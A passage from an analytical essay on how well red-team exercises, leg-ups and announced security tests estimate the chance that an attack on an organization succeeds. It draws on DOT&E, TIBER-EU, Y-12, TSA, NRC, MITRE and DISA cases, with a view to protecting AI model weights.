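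Adobe has tried something similar for organizations. It scores the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, based on the exploit required, the sophistication of the tools, the attacker's skill and the time taken. Getting a foothold may score 1 if it takes a trivial public exploit and 5 if it takes a complex, previously unknown flaw. Scoring each stage separately shows when a theft was easy even though entry was difficult. But Adobe does not publish the weights, and without a group of laboratories to agree on the scoring, another company might give a 4 to a stage that Adobe would score 3.

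### What the clock leaves out

The hours reported for a test rarely include the team's preparation. Suppose a team spends 40 weeks developing a tool, then uses it to break into ten clients in one week each. Each client's report shows one week. Dividing the preparation equally among the clients would raise that to five weeks, and an attacker who had to develop the tool for a single target would need 41. All three figures are correct, but they apply to different attackers. A criminal group that attacks hundreds of firms can spread its development time across them, as the testers do. For an attack on one AI laboratory's unusual systems, the full 41 weeks may be the better guide.

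Survival analysis also assumes that teams that stop would have had the same prospects as those that continue. This is reasonable if the contract ended on a date fixed in advance, but not if the teams stopped because they had run out of ideas. In the example with five teams, the constant hazard implies that both unsuccessful teams would eventually have got in. If they had run out of ideas, the share that ever succeeds might stay at 60 percent. Some of the Chalmers students, by contrast, stopped because taking over the server had been so easy that they lost interest. A log should therefore record why each attempt ended. It should also mark teams that the defenders caught and removed, because detection could equally stop a real attacker.

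Testers may also take longer than they need. A team with a fixed six-week contract gains nothing by finishing in two, and a team paid by the hour has a reason to continue. The Chalmers researchers found that students tended to under-report their working time, which is the opposite error. They also avoided announcing a deadline at first, because they expected it to change how the students used their time. Automatic logs can correct some of these errors, but they don't record planning or any work on computers outside the test.

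The hardest problem is separating the target's resistance from the team's ability. Suppose a fast team needs 2 weeks to break into Company X and 6 to break into Company Y, while a slow team needs 5 and 15. Both teams take three times as long at Y. But if X hires only the slow team and Y only the fast one, the reports will show 5 weeks for X and 6 for Y, and the companies will look almost equally secure. Having the same teams attack both companies would reveal the difference. Half the teams should start with X and half with Y, because what they learn at one company may speed up their work at the other.

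## How does a red team differ from a real attacker?

Even a very able red team works under limits that a real attacker does not have, and it also gets help that a real attacker does not get. The exercise tends to understate p, the chance that a real attack of that class succeeds, if the testers are weaker than the attacker, and to overstate it if they are stronger.

### Where testers are weaker

Testers usually have much less time than real attackers. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), pays red teams to attack American military commands during exercises. Its fiscal 2021 review, *Cyber Assessment Program*, puts the usual length of an exercise or test at one to two weeks, whereas a state may work on one target for a year or more. At the constant hazard of 3/66 per week from the earlier example, a team has a 9 percent chance of success within two weeks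 and a 69 percent chance within 26. A short test therefore understates what a patient attacker could do, even one no more skilled than the testers.

Testers' tools are also less secret. Many teams use the same public or commercial attack programs, which antivirus companies have studied, so defenders may block a known program but miss the same method carried out with an unfamiliar one. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 describes work on a way to alter the recognizable features of red-team tools so that virus scanners miss them. Testers have little reason to use a valuable secret flaw on a client, because they must explain afterwards how they got in, and the product's maker will then probably fix it. A state can spread the cost of the same flaw over many targets, so RAND warns against judging an attack by the full price of its tools (for example, $500,000 for a way into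 the Chrome browser).

A client can let testers into its own systems but not into its suppliers'. An exercise that leaves out suppliers' systems understates the risk from attackers willing to go through them. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon was moving classified data to commercial clouds under contracts that did not let its red teams test the vendors' infrastructure independently. By 2023 its main cloud contracts and a new law required such tests, but the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was still reporting that limited access had prevented them.

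A client also cannot consent to a crime against somebody else. Testers may trick an employee into opening a file, but they may not blackmail the employee, threaten a relative or burgle an engineer's home. These limits also make the exercise understate p, most of all for targets whose computers are so well protected that people are the easiest way in.

Testers must also avoid serious damage. According to DOT&E, exercise leaders seldom allow realistic cyber effects because these could spoil the rest of the training. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still describes "controlled, low-impact effects". This restriction matters more for sabotage than for theft, since a thief usually wants everything to keep running. For sabotage, the exercise understates the attacker's power and doesn't test how well defenders can recover, so the total harm could be larger or smaller than expected.

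### Where testers are stronger

Clients often give testers a foothold, source code or a map of the network, which can save weeks of searching. An exercise with this help overstates p for an outsider, but perhaps not for an insider who would already have the same things.

Testers also know exactly what they are after, and often where it is. A thief who wants model weights may first have to find the servers that hold them, and the search could trigger an alarm. Telling testers the location makes the exercise overstate p.

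Immunity from prosecution has a less certain effect. A tester who is caught faces only minor consequences, whereas a spy may go to prison or cause a diplomatic crisis. Testers can therefore try risky routes, such as walking into the building, that a real attacker might rule out. This usually raises the estimate of p, but it can also lower it, because bold testers may set off alarms that a more careful attacker would have avoided.

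The testers' success rate would estimate a lower limit on p if they were weaker than the attacker in every respect, and an upper limit if they were stronger in every respect. Many exercises give the testers some advantages, such as a network map, and some handicaps, such as a two-week limit. Nobody knows how far these offset each other, so the result may be too high or too low. A client that wants an upper limit should give the testers everything the attacker could have and more, while one that wants a lower limit should give them no help that the attacker would lack.

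### Which attacks on model weights can an exercise test?

RAND groups 38 ways to steal model weights into nine categories. It did not sort them by whether testers could try them, but we can do so roughly if we assume that the testers are a commercial team and that their client can consent only to attacks on its own property and accounts.

| RAND's category | Methods | Can an ordinary exercise test it? | Reasons |
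|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Directly | Phishing, password cracking and the use of exposed passwords need only the client's consent |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Directly | Testers can look for faulty settings, stray copies of the weights and weaker ways to log in |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Directly for known flaws, otherwise mostly by simulation | Testers lack a state's stock of secret flaws, but the client can run their program for them as if they had used one |
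| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Mostly directly | Testers can attack the machine-learning software and try to copy the model through its public interface; tampering with outside software needs simulation |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Directly for stealth, not at all for force | Testers can slip past guards and plant devices, but nobody can safely stage a realistic armed break-in or military takeover |
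| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Mostly by simulation | Testers can look for coding errors in the login system but cannot put a back door into a supplier's encryption; the client can issue them forged credentials |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Mostly by simulation | Wiretaps may involve other people's lines, and reading stray signals from equipment takes rare skills; the client can hand over what such an attack would yield |
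| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Only by simulation | The suppliers have not consented, but the client can install a harmless altered update |
| Human intelligence | 5 | By simulation for planted insiders, not at all for extortion | A tester can take a job or an employee's account, but no ethical test shows who would give in to real threats |

Physical tests are practical even at guarded sites. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E ran nine missions in which teams tried to get into secure military facilities. At several facilities, the teams found weaknesses that opened a way into the networks.

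The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed relatively little about ordinary digital attacks (the first three rows of the table and the row on access control). They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, much of which an exercise can only simulate or must leave out. An ordinary exercise therefore gives most of its direct evidence on the questions where the experts disagreed least.

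### Copying known attackers

The usual reference for adversary emulation is ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. It lists attackers' aims during an intrusion (such as getting in or stealing passwords), the techniques that serve each aim, and the groups that investigators have seen using them. A red team picks a group, arranges its known techniques in a plausible order and carries them out, noting which ones the defenders stop or detect.

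The catalogue contains only attacks that somebody discovered. Suppose a state uses a noisy method in half of its attacks and a quiet one in the other half, and investigators discover 40 percent of the noisy attacks and 4 percent of the quiet ones. Ten of every eleven recorded attacks are then noisy, and a red team that copies the record will use the two methods in that proportion. If the noisy method succeeds 10 percent of the time at a certain company and the quiet one 80 percent, the red team will succeed in about 16 percent of its attacks, while the state will succeed in 45 percent.

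The difference between the methods of red teams and real attackers may well grow over time, because defenders also read the catalogue of techniques that red teams use, and security companies tune their products to it. A company that detects 45 of 50 catalogued techniques has not shown that it would detect 90 percent of real attacks.

This problem is worst for the most capable attackers. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others found out. RAND tried to correct for this by including in its list a few methods for which it had no public evidence, but which several experts said states had used.

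Testers may not learn about an attack even after it has been discovered. DOT&E reports that its teams cannot fully imitate advanced attackers because intelligence about those attackers is secret. A commercial team working from public reports must have even more difficulty than red teams inside the Pentagon.

### Threat-led tests of banks

European bank regulators use a more tailored method. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming". Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms chosen by regulators to undergo similar tests, normally at least once every three years.

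First, an outside intelligence company studies who would want to attack the bank, how they work and what they could learn about it. The bank uses this research to choose at least three scenarios, at most one of which may be based on an imagined future threat. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks while most of the defenders are unaware of the test. Afterwards, the testers and defenders go through the attack together.

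Testing for 12 weeks considerably reduces the bias from short tests. With the same hazard as before, the chance of success is 42 percent, compared with 9 percent for a two-week test. The research also makes testers less likely to spend time on attacks nobody would mount against a bank. But the intelligence company, too, works mainly from attacks that somebody discovered, and a determined state could spend far longer than 12 weeks on an attack.

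To make up for the remaining shortage of time, the European rules allow "leg-ups". If the testers cannot get past a step and have no reasonable alternative, perhaps because time is running out, the trusted agents may give them information or access that lets them continue. For example, if nobody has opened a phishing email by week five, a trusted agent might run the testers' program on an ordinary laptop, as happened at CISA's Organization B. Without the leg-up, the bank would learn nothing about its inner defences from the remaining seven weeks.

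### How a leg-up changes the estimate

Like an assumed-breach test, an exercise with a leg-up estimates only the chance of the later stages. Suppose that a team has a 10 percent chance of getting into a bank in the time allowed, a 50 percent chance of taking over the Windows domain once inside, and a 60 percent chance of reaching the payment system from there. The chance of doing all three is:

p = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 percent

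If the trusted agents let the team in, it has a 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, chance of reaching the payment system. A bank that counts a success with this help as an ordinary one overstates p tenfold.

If the trusted agents provide entry whenever the team fails to get in, every team ends up inside, and teams reach the payment system in about 30 percent of exercises whether the chance of getting in unaided is 1 percent or 90 percent. The headline result then contains no information about the outer defences. To keep that information, the bank should record the failed attempts at entry as a censored result, with the weeks or hours spent, and treat everything after the leg-up as a separate trial.

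The 30 percent figure is still useful as an estimate of the danger from an attacker who is sure to get in eventually but is no better than the testers after that. It is also an upper limit on p for any attacker who is no better than the testers once inside, because the chance of entry cannot exceed 100 percent. A bank that distrusts its estimate of the first step can plan around the 30 percent, though that figure may overstate the danger.

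Multiplying the stages' probabilities of success is valid only if the leg-up puts the testers where a real attacker would be, which is hard to arrange. An intruder who spent two months getting in has learned about the network on the way and may have left traces that defenders could find. The trusted agents may start the testers on a typical laptop, whereas a real intruder gets in through whichever machine is weakest. A leg-up can therefore make the later stages look harder or easier than they would be for a real attacker.

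If a red team is given a head start, such as network access, and still fails, that can be good evidence for the inner defences. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reports that at least two military commands had protected their headquarters networks so well that red teams "were unable to penetrate or maneuver when given network accesses". This is more impressive than stopping the same teams from getting in, though how impressive depends on how good the teams were.

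### The Pentagon's threat gap

*FY19 Cybersecurity* described a "widening gap" between DOT&E's red teams and state attackers. Of the eight teams it lists as certified by the National Security Agency, several could imitate attackers' software and methods well, but most worked at the level of a moderate threat or below, and none could routinely match an advanced state. Some had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively.

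In fiscal 2021 DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies knew of advanced attackers with what its red teams could imitate. The most frequent shortfalls were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak methods, unrealistic rules of engagement and no coherent plan for a whole campaign. DOT&E found the same shortfalls in its fiscal 2022 review and called the gap "large". A year later, it wrote that the teams had lost many experienced members and would need many years to replace them. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the latest annual report, calls for more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and attacks that use AI.

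In most of these reports DOT&E was asking for more money for red teams, which gives it a reason to stress the gap between them and real attackers, and it publishes no figure for the size of that gap. But the shortfalls it names are specific, and nearly all of them would make an exercise understate what a state attacker could do. It also warned in 2021 that exercises without realistic attacks give soldiers and their leaders "a false sense of confidence".

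DOT&E's main remedy for the shortage of time is the "persistent cyber operation", in which a red team stays on a network for months. The team can explore quietly, gain further privileges and wait for a good moment to act. DOT&E reported in its 2019 review that these operations had found critical weaknesses that nobody had previously detected. One operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months, involved three red teams in several parts of the world and used real intelligence to choose targets. In fiscal 2025, red teams used access they had gained at one command to prepare attacks in another command's region, as a state might.

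The persistent team hands its access to the red team that attacks during the exercise. This works like a leg-up for the second team, except that the persistent team had to break in to get the access. Together, the two operations cover the whole attack, because the persistent operation provides evidence about getting in and the exercise about what happens next.

A six-month operation may involve much less than six months of work. In 2021 DOT&E supported persistent operations at six commands but called them more "part-time" than persistent, because it had too few planners and operators. More time also doesn't fix limited tools or unrealistic rules of engagement. So when DOT&E writes that its teams now find it harder to gain and keep access, the commands' defences may have improved, but the teams may also have fallen further behind the technology they attack.

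### From weaker testers to stronger attackers

If a laboratory can hire only moderately strong testers, their successes are better evidence about a state attacker than their failures. RAND defines its classes of attacker so that each has all the capacities of the classes below it. If a team with OC2 resources succeeds in 30 percent of its attacks, an OC4 operation should therefore be able to succeed at least as often. But if the OC2 team always fails, we can't infer how often an OC4 operation would succeed without assuming how the probability of success rises with the attacker's strength.

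To use such an assumption, the laboratory would need results from testers of at least two strengths, and would have to fit a curve to them and extend it. Suppose that attacks with a budget of $10,000 succeed 5 percent of the time and attacks with $1 million succeed 20 percent of the time. On a logistic curve, a common choice for probabilities, every tenfold increase in budget multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a constant factor, here about 2.2. On another reasonable curve, it multiplies the hazard, −ln(1 − p), by a constant factor, here about 2.1. Or extra money may stop helping after $1 million, because the remaining defences resist every attacker.

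| Budget | Logistic curve | Growing hazard | No gain after $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (OC2) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $1 million (OC3) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $10 million (OC4) | 35% | 37% | 20% |
| $1 billion (OC5) | 72% | 87% | 20% |

All three curves fit the two test results perfectly. Only tests with stronger attackers could show which curve is right, and the laboratory cannot buy those. The two results would also be uncertain. If they came from one success in 20 attacks and four in 20, the 95 percent intervals would run from 0.1 to 25 percent and from 6 to 44 percent, so the data could not rule out a flat line. Budget is also a crude measure of an attacker's strength, since it leaves out a state's infrastructure and legal powers.

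RAND scored eight of the 38 methods as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. This contradicts the assumption behind both rising curves, that a stronger attacker does the same things as a weaker one, only more or better. An attacker who gains a new method may jump from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and no curve fitted to the weaker testers' results would predict the jump.

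It is better to estimate the new methods separately and add them. Suppose the logistic curve is right about familiar methods, so that an OC4 operation using only those would succeed 35 percent of the time. Suppose also that the operation has a 60 percent chance of possessing a secret flaw that gets it onto an engineer's laptop, and that testers who receive such a laptop as a leg-up reach the weights 30 percent of the time. The flaw then gives the attacker a second route with a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent chance of success. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

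1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.18) = 47 percent

Testing with a leg-up measures the 30 percent, but the 60 percent is a judgement about what states possess, and RAND's experts agreed much less about the two most capable categories of attacker, OC4 and OC5, than about weaker ones. The 30 percent comes from ordinary testers, and a state's operators would probably do better from the same laptop.

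## What changes when defenders know that a test is coming?

Defenders who learn about a test in advance may work harder than usual or prepare for one particular attack. The red team's success rate then understates p on an ordinary day, even if the same people would face a real attacker.

### Four kinds of foreknowledge

Defenders can know the date of a test, its scenario, the testers' methods or the scoring rule. Each helps them in a different way.

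| What the defenders know | What they can do during the test | What happens on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Cancel leave, put the best people on shift and read every alert | The usual staff work at the usual pace |
| The scenario, such as the target and the route | Wait at the right door | The attacker may use another door |
| The testers' methods, such as their tools or disguises | Look for exactly those signs | The attacker may show other signs |
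| The scoring rule | Do whatever earns points, such as raising an alert about everything | Staff cannot keep up with the false alarms |

Even if defenders know only the date of a test, the result can change a great deal. In an invented example, an operations centre normally investigates 30 percent of the alerts an intruder sets off, but 80 percent when it expects a test. If an intrusion sets off three alerts and the staff treat each one independently, they miss all three 34 percent of the time on an ordinary day (0.7³) and less than 1 percent of the time during the test (0.2³). A report based on the test would understate the intruder's chance of going unnoticed by a factor of more than 40.

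### The guards at Y-12

Y-12, a US Department of Energy (DOE) site in Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards defeated four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of the four, so the site manager became suspicious and called for an inquiry. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirms that two of the guards who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test.

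Both guards denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors watched the simulations themselves and concluded that a guard would be able to tell from certain early events which attack was starting. They judged the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

A live test at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks and staged a few to check the simulations. The guards did better than the simulations predicted, which might mean the simulations were too pessimistic. But the guards had seen the scenarios beforehand, so their preparation might also explain the result, and the exercise could not show which explanation was right.

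The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described leaks going back to the mid-1980s, under several contractors. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told the guards which building and target would be attacked, exactly how many attackers there would be and where a diversion would take place. Witnesses also said guards followed the mock attackers on their tour of the site and parked trucks to use as cover. Managers swapped in their best people and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards disabled the sensors that registered laser "hits" on them by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

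The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the guards, denied passing on secret information. They said that training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. This could explain some of the stories about training, but not those about the trucks or the sensors. A Wackenhut official had also acknowledged the past use of standby guards. Wackenhut had a motive to look good because DOE considered its performance when setting its fee. Its staff also helped plan the tests that its guards would take.

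Y-12 had a similar problem again in 2012, which the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) investigates. After a security breach at the site that July, federal inspectors planned to test the guards' knowledge, but the guards received the questions beforehand. According to Oak Ridge Today, the guard company said its employees had not meant to do anything wrong, and the inspector general asked DOE to define clearly when tests should use trusted agents.

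### Warnings at American airports

Undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) try to get past passenger screening at American airports. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) describes how, between August 2003 and May 2004, staff in the airport's control centre followed these testers by camera and on foot and sent the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. The tip-offs ended after an employee of the screening contractor refused to take part.

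TSA managers at the airport said they had never ordered anybody to broadcast descriptions, but the contractor's staff gave evidence that a TSA manager had given the order verbally. The managers had a legitimate reason to want close coordination. In February 2003 a security breach had emptied the airport's largest terminal at an estimated cost of $800,000, and later that month journalists had run unauthorized tests.

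In a more widely reported case, TSA emailed a "Notice of Possible Security Test" to about 388 field officials on April 28, 2006. It described two people who were testing airports with fake identity cards and a boarding pass with an altered date, and noted that the woman's card showed somebody of another race. It also advised alerting the companies that staffed the security lines. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already received it.

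The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that the two testers were the office's own. They were at the third of 14 airports, and four of the email's recipients worked at three of the airports they had yet to test. Nobody at TSA told the office about the leak, so it had no chance to change its testers or methods.

TSA replied that there was no evidence the email had compromised any test. It said that airport police had already spread the warning, and that its duty officer had been worried about people posing as federal employees. The inspectors did not believe this explanation, because TSA had alerted neither the FBI nor its own intelligence section. Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reports on a hearing at which Bennie Thompson, then chair of the House homeland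 security committee, accused the government of trying to "cheat its way through its mid-term exams".

The inspectors established that the testers' methods had leaked to officials in the field, but not that any checkpoint screener received the warning or caught a tester because of it. They were also not neutral, since the leak concerned their own tests. Comparing results from before and after the email would have given some evidence of its effect, though only three airports were tested before it.

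### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, stages mock attacks on each plant every three years. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that the NRC told plants the date 8 to 12 weeks in advance. A plant therefore spends at most 12 weeks out of 156, or about 8 percent of the time, preparing for a known date.

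GAO staff watched three inspections and saw other ways guards could anticipate the attacks. The NRC used the same schedule of day and night attacks each time, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed period began. During a safety walk-through before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have given away that evening's targets. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking positions inside the fence. Many people had access to the scenarios after signing a confidentiality form. The NRC answered that attackers sometimes wait longer to keep guards uncertain, and that it had revised its walk-through procedures and told inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge. GAO did not show that any guard had used these clues.

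Guards at one nuclear plant acted on a known limit of the test. NRC rules fix the number of attackers a plant must be able to withstand. Once the guards had accounted for that many, some left their outdoor posts and moved inside, leaving a hole in the fence unguarded. A real attacker could have kept a second group in reserve.

Despite the notice, attackers got inside this plant's fence in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although problems with the laser equipment and the referees left it unclear whether guards had "shot" them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

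### Why a forewarned failure is stronger evidence

If a warning helps the defenders, an attack that succeeds anyway is stronger evidence of weakness than the same success without a warning. Suppose strong organizations stop 60 percent of unannounced attacks and weak ones stop 10 percent, and a warning raises these figures to 90 and 50 percent. An attack is then 2.25 times as likely to succeed against a weak organization as against a strong one without a warning, and five times as likely with one.

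| Test | If the defenders stop the attack, the odds of "strong" multiply by | If the attack succeeds, the odds of "weak" multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | 60/10 = 6 | 90/40 = 2.25 |
| Announced | 90/50 = 1.8 | 50/10 = 5 |

On these figures, if the defenders expected the attack, a successful defence is much less informative, because half of the weak organizations would also have managed it, and a failed defence is more than twice as informative. The attackers' success rate in announced tests can serve as a lower limit on p for the same attackers on an ordinary day, but not as an upper limit.

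A test could understate protection if the warning made the defence worse. Guards who expect an attack on one building may leave another exposed, but this will rarely affect a test whose scenario matches the warning. Analysts who know that a test is under way may dismiss a real intrusion as part of it, but that helps real attackers, not the testers.

### Product tests with a published syllabus

MITRE, which keeps the ATT&CK catalogue, has run public tests of security vendors' products since 2018. In each round it picks one or more known attackers, recreates their methods in a laboratory network and records which steps each product detects or blocks. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) describes this as a kind of open-book test, because MITRE announces the attackers beforehand. Lex Crumpton, an engineer at MITRE, says vendors receive a document on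 techniques and scope but don't know which techniques the team will choose.

Vendors can also adjust their products during the evaluation. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that vendors in the 2024 round had a day to change settings or add detection rules and then try again, which defenders can't do against a real attacker. MITRE labels the resulting detections, so readers can exclude them. CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* reports that 24 of the 29 vendors in an earlier round had configuration changes and delayed detections.

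MITRE does not rank the products, so vendors can choose a measure that makes their own product look good. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined a claim by CrowdStrike, a large vendor, that it had detected 100 percent of the 20 steps in one round. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones. The product recorded 152 of these (87 percent) and raised an alarm for only 64 (37 percent).

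In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts on all kinds of noise. This can improve a detection score, but at a real company it would cause the same problem that CISA's Organization A had, where thousands of false alarms hid the few alerts that mattered. The next year, MITRE included a test in which every action was harmless, which penalizes vendors for raising alerts about everything. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three of the 11 vendors blocked something in that test.

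The average detection score in MITRE's tests was about 75 percent in 2022, 73 percent in 2023 and close to 100 percent in 2025. But between 2022 and 2025 the number of participants fell from 30 to 11, and the weaker ones left. MITRE also imitates different attackers each year, so the higher average does not show that products improved.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from MITRE's evaluations in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that each said it wanted to focus on developing its products. Palo Alto Networks (2025) added that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds without delays or configuration changes, which suggests it had little left to gain. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the test too hard that year. Igal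 Gofman, a director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security, although CrowdStrike took part.

Some of these companies have since joined a rival test. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and others are taking part in PIVOT, which is run by the British company SE Labs. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from two outside research firms have checked the evidence.

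MITRE has also tried telling defenders less in advance. In a 2022 round for companies that monitor clients' networks, it withheld the attacker's identity, the time of the attack and the techniques until the end, as Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Strikes Oil in MITRE Engenuity Managed Services Evaluation* describes. But Red Canary, another participant, recalls setting up its tools in an environment specially configured for the evaluation. Anything suspicious there was almost certainly part of the test, whereas in ordinary work analysts must first decide whether unusual activity in a busy network matters.

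### Reasons to announce a test

Some tests are too dangerous to keep entirely secret. A guard with a loaded weapon might shoot a tester, and network staff who believe an intrusion is real might shut down a hospital's computers to stop it. TSA's own covert testers notify selected people immediately before each test, to protect themselves. The DHS inspectors give advance notice to the senior TSA official at the airport, partly to avoid disrupting flights. GAO accepted the need for safety walk-throughs and for positioning the attackers beforehand, even though both can give away the plan.

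Announced tests are also cheaper and easier to arrange. The client can schedule them for a quiet week, and testers can ask defenders questions instead of spending time hiding from them. When the two sides work together openly, defenders can see at once which action set off which alert, and the two sides can repeat a step until the defenders catch it. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, defends MITRE's programme on these grounds, as a way for vendors and defenders to learn together.

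Preparing for a test can also bring lasting improvements. Clancy says the evaluations give vendors a reason to upgrade their products beforehand, and customers benefit if the upgrades reach them. The nuclear plant's $37 million paid for raised guard posts and new cameras, which stayed in place after the inspectors left. Other preparations, such as putting extra guards on standby, end with the test. An organization that wants to use an announced test as evidence should therefore list what it changed in preparation and check some months later how much of it remains.

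### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell fewer people. If each person who knows about a test has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 10 percent with five people and 55 percent with forty. But if very few people know, there may be nobody on duty who knows about the test when it starts to endanger real work. San Francisco airport adopted a compromise in 2005: TSA tells the control centre that a test is starting but forbids the centre to tell the checkpoint supervisors.

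A random date within a long window makes it harder for an organization to prepare for the test. If it can afford extra staff for only four weeks a year, it can schedule them to cover a known date, but a test on a random day of the year will fall in those weeks only about 8 percent of the time. The client must pay for testers to stay available all year, and the trusted agents must keep the secret for longer. The test may also fall in a bad week for the organization, which is inconvenient but realistic, since attackers look for such weeks. If the staff stay alert all year because a test could come at any time, the organization's protection really has improved.

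Y-12 adopted a cheap method to deal with extra guards. Organizers record where everybody is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. An operations centre could do the same by fixing its staff rota before anyone hears of the test. This doesn't help if the people on duty already know the scenario.

An outside body can write the scenario and keep it until the attack starts, so that defenders don't learn it in advance. The 2004 inquiry at Y-12 recommended reconsidering whether one contractor should both plan the tests and defend against them. An AI laboratory that chose its own testers and scope would have a similar conflict of interest. Outsiders cost money and need time to learn how the site works. They may also propose something unsafe unless an insider reviews the plan, but that review creates another chance for a leak. The questions that leaked in 2012 came from federal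 inspectors, not from the guards' employer.

An organization can measure the effect of a warning by repeating an announced test without notice. If defenders catch 32 of 40 staged events when they expect them and 20 of 40 similar events when they don't, the warning seems to raise the detection rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 50. With the same rates but only ten events in each test, the interval would run from about −10 to 70, so the comparison would show very little. The defenders may also have learned from the announced test, in which case the gap understates the warning's effect. Adding the unannounced test roughly doubles the cost of testing.

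Comparing how staff handle alerts before and during the test is much easier, because most operations centres already log this. Suppose staff normally investigate 40 percent of medium-severity alerts within an hour, but 85 percent during the test. If they investigated 17 of the 20 such alerts that the testers set off, they would probably have investigated about eight on an ordinary day. The analyst has to exclude the testers' own alerts from the comparison and use a baseline from before anybody could have heard about the test. A sudden improvement in the log may also reveal an unadmitted leak, as the guards' unexpected victories did at Y-12.

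## What do the totals published by government agencies show?

Some agencies have commissioned enough attacks to publish totals, though the most complete published record is thirty years old. These totals should overcome the uncertainty that comes from having only two or three exercises. Readers can treat a total as a success rate only if they know how many attacks it covers, how the agency chose the targets and what it counted as a success. To identify a trend, they also need all three to have stayed the same from year to year.

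### DISA's 38,000 attacks

In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the Pentagon's shared networks, began attacking computers at military sites over the internet to see how well protected they were. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) gives the results of the first 38,000 attacks.

| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 38,000 | – |
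| Gained access | About 24,700 | 65% |
| Noticed by the target organization | 988 | 4% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The 65 percent success rate is per attack on a computer system, not per military site. If an attacker tried five machines at one site and the outcomes were independent, at least one attack would succeed 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.35⁵). Machines at one site often share an administrator and therefore the same faults, so the true chance of at least one success is between 65 and 99.5 percent. GAO describes the targets only as "various" sites, so it is unclear how DISA chose them or how well they represented the Pentagon's 2.1 million computers.

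DISA deliberately limited its team to hacker tools from the internet and flaws that earlier security alerts had covered, according to its briefing *Developing the Information Warfare Defense* (Ayers, 1995). The team's 65 percent success rate therefore mostly measures how many administrators had not acted on those alerts. A stronger attacker would have succeeded against at least that share of the same machines.

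The detection figures are harder to obtain from any other source, because real victims cannot count the intrusions they miss. DISA knew exactly how many attacks it had made, so it could count the ones that went undetected.

### The estimate of 250,000 real attacks

Military installations reported 559 real attacks to DISA in 1995. The test results offer a way to estimate how many went unreported, just as planting flaws in a system offers a way to estimate how many flaws testers miss. The targets reported 267 of about 24,700 successful test attacks, or one in 93. If they reported real break-ins at the same rate, 559 reports would mean about 52,000 break-ins.

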